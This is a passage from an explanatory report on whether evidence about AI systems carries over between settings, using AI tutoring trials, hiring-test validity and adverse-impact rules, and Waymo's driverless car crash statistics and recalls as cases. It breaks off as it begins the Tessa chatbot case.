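Combining many studies doesn't help if the studies are poor. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 pooled analyses of AI in education, all with positive results. The auditors found serious flaws in the research.

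Two studies released in October, both led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, show how much results depend on the product and how people use it. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that about 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, got access to a math tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Liu's team did not assign students at random, so the frequent users may have been more motivated. But district administrators said of Goblins, "We have to have this," in a video quoted by Accelerate, which commissioned the study.

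Liu's other study tested an AI assistant that the university had built and was considering for all 40,000 of its students. The provost had asked for a pilot first. In fall 2025, Liu randomly picked 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the others taught the same courses without it. Students in the classes with the assistant were less engaged and got lower grades. Randomizing by professor was sensible because students in one class share a teacher and can influence each other's habits. The pilot gave the university a strong reason to hold back, but a good result there could not have given other universities an equally strong reason to go ahead.

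Other recent trials are more encouraging, at least about benefits. Google Cloud reports that Guided Learning, a feature of Gemini, improved math results in a randomized trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a trial of an AI lesson planner with 464 teachers at 108 schools. Teachers in the AI group spent 76% as much time on preparation as the others. In an earlier trial with ChatGPT the figure was 69%, so the time savings held up with a different tool. In both trials, though, teachers used the AI less over the ten weeks, a decline that a shorter pilot would not have shown.

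Eedi and Google have also repeated their own trial on a larger scale. According to Eedi, it involved 1,525 students at 10 schools for 12 weeks, with results due in summer 2026. Each student stayed with one kind of help throughout, and the main outcome was an independent standardized test. Under the trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), 750 students were to use the AI. If none of them received a harmful draft, the upper bound would fall from 4% to 0.4% per student, but only from 45% to 26% per school. Tutors again reviewed every message, so the trial can't show how students would fare with the AI alone.

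Trials planned in England for 2027 should fill some of the other gaps. In *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the Education Endowment Foundation seeks up to 51 schools for a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning in math homework, 63 for one on science revision and 20 for one on biology. Students in the science trial will take a test without AI one to two weeks after revising, and researchers in the biology trial will test what students remember after about three weeks.

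## Hiring tools: when one employer's results are used by another

Employers have much more evidence about hiring tests than the few trials schools have for AI tutors, because psychologists have spent decades comparing how the same kinds of test perform at different employers. Their findings give more reason than the sepsis alarm results to expect that a test that works at one employer will work at another. But most of this research covers interviews and tests designed before AI, and it deals mainly with how well a test picks good workers. A test can do that equally well at two employers and still shut out a particular group at only one of them.

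### Predicting performance and shutting out a group

In hiring, a test's validity is how well its scores predict job performance. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 if scores are unrelated to performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and the validity is 0.31, about 60% of applicants in the top half on the test would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% of applicants picked by coin toss. An employer can check validity only among the people it hires, because it never learns how the others would have done. A pilot therefore can't show how many good workers the tool turned away.

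Adverse impact means that a selection procedure picks one group at a much lower rate than another. The legal idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could not require a high school diploma or an intelligence test, because these kept out Black applicants and weren't significantly related to doing the job well. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies later set a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer selects 20% of one group and 14% of another, the ratio is 0.70 and the procedure fails the rule.

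A test can be valid and still have adverse impact. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists average score gaps between white and Black test-takers. The gap is 0.79 standard deviations for tests of general mental ability and 0.23 for structured interviews, in which everyone is asked the same job-related questions. The table shows how a gap of 0.23 affects selection rates at three employers that differ only in how selective they are, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

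| White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.95 | Passes |
| 50% | 41% | 0.82 | Passes |
| 10% | 6.5% | 0.65 | Fails |

The interview and the applicants are the same in every row, so an employer that hires one applicant in ten can't rely on a clean result from an employer that hires half.

### Why studies of the same test disagreed

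For much of the twentieth century, a test that predicted performance at one employer often seemed to fail at another, even when the jobs were similar. Many psychologists concluded that a test's validity depends on the details of each workplace, a view called situational specificity. If they were right, every employer would have to run its own study.

In the 1970s, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter replied that most of the disagreement came from sampling error, the chance differences between small groups of employees. Their method, validity generalization, pools many studies and subtracts the variation that chance alone would produce. For a test with a true correlation r and a study of n employees:

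standard deviation of sampling error ≈ (1 − r²) ÷ √(n − 1)

Suppose a hiring test's scores have a correlation of 0.25 with job performance at every employer, and each employer studies 70 people. The standard deviation of the sampling error is 0.11, and 95% of the studies would report a correlation between about 0.02 and 0.46. About 45% of the studies would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those employers might conclude that the test didn't work for them, even though it works equally well at every employer.

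Chance can't explain the differences between the nine hospitals' sepsis results in this way, because even the smallest hospital had tens of thousands of encounters.

Schmidt and Hunter's argument still leaves room for real differences between employers. Suppose the correlations from many studies of 70 people have a standard deviation of 0.15. Variances add, so the standard deviation of true validity is:

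√(0.15² − 0.11²) ≈ 0.10

Chance accounts for more than half of the variance here, as Schmidt and Hunter would expect. But a standard deviation of 0.10 is large compared with an average of 0.25, so an employer still has reason to worry about its own case.

### Lower averages and a wide spread

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of this research became a standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers in the field, including themselves, had overestimated the validity of many tests.

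The error was in how researchers corrected for range restriction. People hired for their high scores on a test have more similar scores than applicants do, which lowers the correlation between their scores and job performance. Researchers raise the observed correlation to compensate. If an employer used the test to hire the top half of applicants, the right increase is about 67%. If it hired them in some other way, the right increase is usually below 10%. In about 80% of the studies, the people tested already had the job, and their employers had almost never used the test to hire them. Researchers still applied large corrections to these studies, which could turn an observed correlation of 0.20 into 0.33 when the right figure was usually below 0.22.

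The revised estimates also show how much validity varies between settings. About 90% of settings should lie above the value in the last column.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation across settings | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Questionnaire on past experience, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
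| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

Schmidt and Hunter were right that many hiring methods carry over from one employer to another. Almost any employer can expect work samples or job knowledge tests to help, but how much they will help is hard to predict. For structured interviews, the correlation with job performance runs from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. At about one employer in ten, unstructured interviews would have no value.

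These figures probably overstate the uncertainty about any single product. Each row combines many tests under one name, so some of the spread comes from differences between tests rather than between employers.

Critics consider the revision premature. They object that it leaves most studies uncorrected for range restriction and depends on subjective decisions about which studies to correct. If they are right, the true averages are higher. Practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that the lower figures match what they find in their own companies, but range restriction may depress those local results as well. The argument is mostly about the averages, and an employer would face a wide spread around either set of averages.

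None of these estimates covers AI hiring tools. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough validity studies of game-based tests, recorded video interviews and software that scores essays. An AI interviewer may ask the same questions as a human one but score the answers differently, so its vendor can't assume that the 0.42 for structured interviews applies.

### Weighing borrowed evidence against local data

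A small employer may learn more from other employers' results than from its own. Suppose a company gives a mental ability test to 30 new hires and finds a correlation of only 0.05 with their later performance. The average elsewhere is 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between settings. Sampling error in a study of 30 people has a standard deviation of about 0.17. A weighted average of the two sources gives the local result a weight of:

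0.14² ÷ (0.14² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.4

The best estimate for the company is about 0.20, closer to the average elsewhere than to its own result. With 300 hires, the weight on the local result would rise to about 0.9 and the estimate would fall to about 0.08. This simple calculation ignores the corrections for imperfect measures of performance, but it shows why the advice to test everything locally suits a large hospital better than a small firm.

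The calculation requires the average and the spread from many earlier settings. Nobody knows the spread for a new AI tool that only one employer has tried, so the buyer has to guess how similar the two employers are. Thirty hires of its own are too few to check that guess.

### Borrowing a study under federal rules

The EEOC's Guidelines set conditions for this kind of borrowing. An employer doesn't have to validate a procedure that has no adverse impact. If there is adverse impact, it may rely on another employer's or a vendor's study of how well scores predict performance when three conditions hold:

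- The study clearly demonstrates that the procedure is valid and meets the Guidelines' technical standards.
- Workers in both jobs perform substantially the same major tasks, according to an analysis of each job.
- The study examined whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that forms a significant part of the borrower's labor market.

If the employer can't feasibly collect its own fairness evidence, it can go without it for a time. It cannot use the study if other differences are likely to affect validity significantly. Under these terms, a good result with call-center agents would not justify using the same AI interviewer to hire nurses.

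The Guidelines also rule out some of the evidence vendors like to offer, including promotional literature, testimonials and the number of customers who use a product, so a press release about a successful pilot would not count. Evidence that supports using scores to pass or fail applicants may not support using the same scores to rank them, which matters for software that sorts résumés from best to worst.

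Under one provision, agencies usually don't examine the separate steps of a hiring process that has no adverse impact overall, which makes problems with AI screening easier to miss. An AI that screens out too many women could escape notice if interviewers later favor the women who remain.

The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called their validation requirements unlawful in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Title VII is the main US law against employment discrimination. Under the opinion, officials should presume that tests are related to the job, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office also objected to the amount of paperwork, counting 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a study that compares test scores with job performance.

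The opinion does not have the force of law, and workers can still bring adverse impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But agencies have begun to act on it. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* gives July 31 as the effective date and predicts limited practical impact on private employers. The EEOC put rescinding the Guidelines on its agenda in July, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It had sent a proposal to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

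Rescission would change what employers have to document for federal agencies without making one employer's results any more relevant to another. A careful buyer would still want to know whether the two employers' jobs and applicants were similar.

### Shared audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias no more than a year before they use them. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' results and doesn't require evidence that scores predict job performance.

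Several employers can share an audit based on their combined data. Under the city's rules, an employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The exception for new users is practical, since they have no data to contribute. But it lets them start using the tool based on other employers' results, and unlike the Guidelines, the law doesn't require the jobs to be similar.

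Pooling can also hide one employer's bad result. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and each selects 20% of the first group. Nine of them select 18% of the second group, and the tenth selects 10%. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.86, which is above four fifths.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 a day, though a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

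### A pilot with 100 applicants per group

An employer that tests a tool on its own applicants can still get the wrong answer by chance. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 20% for one group and 14% for another, so it should fail the four-fifths test. The employer tries it on 100 applicants from each group.

On average, the tool would select 20 people from the first group and 14 from the second. To pass, the second number must be at least 0.8 times the first, or 16 if the first is exactly 20. The tool therefore falls short by 2 people on average. But both numbers vary by chance, and the standard deviation of the shortfall is:

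√(100 × 0.14 × 0.86 + 0.8² × 100 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 4.7

A shortfall of 2 is less than half a standard deviation, so the tool would pass about one pilot in three. With 1,000 applicants per group it would pass about 9% of the time, and with 3,000, about 1%.

Small pilots also produce false alarms. If the tool selected 20% of both groups in the long run, one group's rate would fall below four fifths of the other's in about 40% of pilots with 100 applicants each. A significance test would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would miss more of the real problems. The employer would need about 615 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 20% and 14% at the usual 5% significance level.

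When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's Guidelines allow agencies to consider results over a longer period, or from employers that used the procedure in the same way in similar circumstances. Combining employers' data is sensible for this purpose because it reduces the chance error that makes small pilots unreliable.

### One vendor, thousands of employers

Combining customers' data does not remove errors that come from the software. If a vendor trains a model on past hiring decisions that favored younger people, every customer may get the same bias. Five hundred customers with no complaints would not be 500 independent tests for such a flaw, because they all use the same software, which either has the flaw or doesn't.

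The customers may also all have failed to look for the problem. Neither audits under Local Law 144 nor the Uniform Guidelines cover age, so every customer could have a clean audit for a tool that rejects older applicants too often. A faulty update could also reach all of them at once, after years of good results with the previous version.

Sharing a vendor also makes the harm worse for the people affected. Suppose each screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified applicant applies for ten jobs. If the ten employers use different tools whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If they all use the same model and it gives the applicant the same score each time, the chance is 20%. Real cases fall in between, because jobs differ and employers choose different settings. A pilot at one employer would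 record only one rejection in any of these cases.

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, alleges this kind of repeated rejection. He says its AI blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026). In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court also let claims under California law go ahead in June 2026. The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII does not address age claims, which fall under a different law. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

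Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026, in which Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. It also argues that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. A hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027.

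Workday's argument about configuration may not defeat the group claims, but it is a good reason for employers not to rely on each other's results. A clean record at one customer is weak evidence about another that uses different features or a stricter cutoff, if settings matter as much as Workday argues. If they matter little, the customers' records all depend on the same few models. Before relying on another customer's results, an employer would need to know which features and versions that customer used, for which jobs, and how many applicants it turned away.

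## Driverless cars: rare deaths and the move to a new city

Road crashes are much easier to count than the harm done by hiring software, which nobody has fully counted because wrongly rejected applicants seldom find out. Crashes leave damaged cars, police reports and insurance claims, and US officials publish the number of deaths per mile driven. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has also required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. As a result, researchers have counted rare failures more carefully for driverless cars than for most other AI systems. But deaths are so rare per mile that a company can run its cars for years without learning their death rate.

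### The miles needed without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With each mile as one exposure, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives the distance a car must cover without a death for 95% confidence that its rate is no higher:

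n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive about 274 million miles.

The figure applies only if nobody dies. After one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles. Meeting that standard also shows only that the cars are no worse than people. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) quotes the RAND study's figure of about 5 billion miles to show that a car is safer than human drivers if its death rate is 20% below theirs. Over that distance, we would expect about 43 deaths with the car and 54 with human drivers, and a smaller gap could easily be chance. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 5 billion miles would take 25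 years.

Computer scientists had already described this problem in 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing can show that they are. Suppose a flight-control program must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand.

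Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a recent comment by Strigini on the RAND study. Strigini considers the study's conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance a car has driven without an accident. He also notes that the calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. A developer can therefore try to do better by adding other evidence, but has to be careful when the car gets new software or moves to a new city.

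### Adding evidence from before the road test

Bayesian methods can combine a clean record with earlier evidence, but the result may depend heavily on the prior, as in the X-ray dye example. Few engineers can justify a complete probability distribution for a car's death rate. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires them to justify much less.

The analysis starts with what engineers believe before any road test. In one example, they are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. They might base this on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, since they can verify such a system more easily than a neural network.

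Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. This prior assigns the 90% probability to the car being exactly 100 times safer than a human, the least safe the belief allows. It assigns the other 10% to the car being very slightly more dangerous than a human. A safer car would satisfy the claim, and a much more dangerous one would probably have killed someone early on, so a clean record would soon rule it out.

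Bayes' rule then gives the confidence in the claim after a clean record:

confidence = (0.9 × a) ÷ (0.9 × a + 0.1 × b)

Here a is the safer car's chance of a clean record and b is the more dangerous car's. After 69 million miles, a is 0.99 and b is 0.47, so the confidence is 95%. Zhao and colleagues report the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two rows.

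| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

In the 90% case, most of the confidence comes from the engineers' belief, and 69 million miles of driving add only five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to justify such strong beliefs. Their method is useful because it shows how much of a safety claim depends on such beliefs.

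By the paper's formula, a single death would raise the mileage needed to support the claim from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the prior that gives the claim the least support is one in which a safe car is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car isn't safe.

### From city A to city B

Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and the company wants to operate in city B. The assessor thinks the car is probably no more dangerous in B than in A. The strength of that belief affects how far the car must drive in B before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe there as a human driver.

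| Confidence that the car is no more dangerous in B than in A | Miles without a death needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last row looks paradoxical because City B needs more than twice the 69 million miles that City A needed, even though the car has a clean record in A and is probably no worse in B.

The explanation lies in the prior that gives the claim about B the least support. With 80% confidence, it contains three possibilities:

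| Possibility | Probability before driving | Chance of 69 million miles in A without a death | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than a human in both cities | 70% | 99% | 0.695 |
| Slightly more dangerous than a human in both | 10% | 47% | 0.047 |
| Almost perfect in A, slightly more dangerous than a human in B | 20% | almost 100% | 0.200 |

The 70% is the smallest possible overlap between the 90% belief about A and the 80% belief that B is no worse. Dividing 0.695 by the sum of the three products gives 74%, the assessor's confidence about B before the car has driven there. More driving in A can rule out a car that is dangerous in both cities but not one that is dangerous only in B, so no number of clean miles in A can raise the confidence about B above 78% (0.70 ÷ 0.90).

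An assessor could ignore A and start afresh in B with the original 69 million miles only if they were 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human in B. The example assumes that confidence only for A. If the backup system is known to work equally well in both cities, the assessor can justify the same confidence for B, and the paradox disappears. If the backup system was tested only in conditions found in A, the extra miles are needed because the assessor doesn't know how it will behave in B.

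The 170 million miles are a worst case under these beliefs, not a forecast. Still, a new city can easily be more dangerous for an unchanged car. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn that a single overall failure rate can hide poor performance in conditions such as heavy rain. Suppose a car causes 1 death per 100 million miles in dry weather and 20 in heavy rain. If 1% of its miles in one city are in heavy rain and the rest are dry, its overall rate there is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. In a city where 10% are in heavy rain, the rate is 2.9.

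Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to software updates, treating the old version as city A and the new version as city B.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo published.

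| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

These reductions, of 82%, 82% and 95%, are far too large to be chance. Even for the three most serious crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than the overall driving population.

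Some of the reduction may come from empty cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so there are fewer people to injure. But Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injury crashes.

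The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies must report even minor crashes that most drivers would not, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

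| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Crashes worth reporting to police, IIHS analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | not included |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's analysis but one of the smallest in the IIHS analysis. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also weights its human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and human drivers generally crash more in dense areas. The IIHS result for Austin comes from a small sample. Both analyses show an overall benefit, but its size in each city depends heavily on the method.

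IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless miles. Cruise, for example, had 50 crashes worth reporting to the police, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is a lot. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

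The data show much less about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had none over that distance, its record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The national rate isn't quite the right comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

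Cars in a single city can drive too few miles to give a reliable rate even for serious injuries. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It combines all of Waymo's software versions, because splitting the data would leave too few miles for each. Combining them makes sense for measuring the company's overall effect on road safety, but the combined data can't show whether this month's software is as safe as last year's.

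### Failures after updates and in new conditions

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. After a software update on August 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but then drove past it while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which led it to sometimes classify a stopped car as being in a bus's way.

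Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles before this release, but those miles could not reveal a fault introduced by the new version. The first known case came on September 22, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. Police issued 12 citations over the following weeks. No car had hit anyone by the time Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, between November 5 and 17.

The incidents continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more in November after Waymo said it had fixed the software. By January, the district had counted about two dozen in total, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into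 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update.

At least one of the later cases involved a human error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes this case, which occurred in Austin on January 12. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove on. A safety claim about such a service has to cover its remote staff as well as its software.

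Waymo argues that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. That may be true, since five human drivers illegally passed the same bus that morning. Checking the claim would require comparing violations per encounter with a stopped school bus rather than per mile, because most miles involve no school bus.

Other failures appeared in conditions that were rare in Waymo's earlier driving. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reports that an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which isn't among the five areas in Waymo's crash comparison. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it worked on a permanent fix, restricted their access to faster roads where flash floods might occur.

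In July 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars sometimes failed to recognize the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The problem continued in the fall, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In one case, a car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

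California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety," and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. It also recalled them a second time because the cars did not always stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not change its crash comparison even if that comparison included freeways. Waymo argues that its good results help confirm that its process for approving new software works and will give similar results in new areas. The crash rates in five areas support this for ordinary city driving. The floods and freeway closures are good reasons to be less confident when conditions change, and the repeated school-bus incidents show that a fix needs separate evidence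 that it works.

### When minor crashes can stand in for deaths

If deaths are too rare to count, researchers can count something more frequent that tends to accompany them. Whether this works depends on the second factor in a simple identity:

deaths per mile = injury crashes per mile × deaths per injury crash

Waymo has good data on injury crashes per mile. Its cars have less than a fifth as many as human drivers, so their death rate could match the human one only if their injury crashes were more than five times as deadly as those of human drivers.

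That is unlikely on the city streets in the data. About 3 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes caused a serious injury or death, or 1.6%. For human drivers, it was 58 of 1,024, or 5.7%. So Waymo's injury crashes seem less severe, and its cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile on these streets, though the data can't show how many fewer.

The types of crash help explain the difference. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, found that driverless vehicles were rarely the ones that struck another vehicle. Crashes at intersections fell by 96%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, it becomes a smaller share of the crashes that remain. Waymo's mix seems to have shifted toward less dangerous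 crashes, but another company's could shift the other way. Its cars could avoid all minor crashes but occasionally fail to see a stopped truck at 65 miles per hour.

Minor crashes are a reasonable substitute for fatal ones when both have the same causes, when roughly the same share of minor crashes turn deadly, and when the driving conditions are the same. More serious crashes are usually a better guide to deaths but take longer to count. The human rate of serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, so a company would need about 14 million miles without either to show that its rate is no higher, compared with 275 million for deaths alone. The mildest crashes are probably a poor guide. In 41% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle crashes Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

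Counts of minor crashes are no substitute for counts of deaths when a danger seldom causes minor crashes. A car may enter a closed freeway lane ten times without doing damage and then kill a road worker. For such dangers, it makes more sense to count the violations and divide by the number of times the car encounters a closed lane or a stopped school bus. Some Austin school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, which makes such a count possible.

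A more common substitute is the disengagement, when a safety driver takes over from the car during testing. Zhao and colleagues consider it a poor measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and inattentive ones miss real dangers. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements could fall faster than the danger. A company judged by this number also has an incentive to discourage its drivers from taking over. Even a real downward trend is weak evidence about the latest software, because any update can make the car worse.

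The records also need enough detail to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses the example of a monitor that decides whether to interrupt the car's planned maneuver. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that counts failures without recording which kind occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use it cautiously.

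Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths caused by human drivers. But a set of human crashes can't include failures that only a driverless service would have, such as a car driving past a school bus because a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

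## Two chatbots that passed their trials: Tessa and a ChatGPT update

Waymo's engineers wrote the update that led its cars to pass stopped school buses, so the company at least knew that its software had changed. An organization that gets its AI from a vendor may not know when the software changes. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) learned that its prevention chatbot, Tessa, was giving users dieting advice. Tessa had done well in a randomized trial, but the trial tested an earlier version of the software.

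### The scripted version

The chatbot Tessa led users through Body Positive, a program of eight conversations on subjects such as body image, the media, eating and exercise. The program came from an online course that worked better with a human moderator, but moderators cost too much to reach large numbers of people. University researchers therefore wrote Tessa's replies in advance and ran them on software from X2AI, now called Cass.

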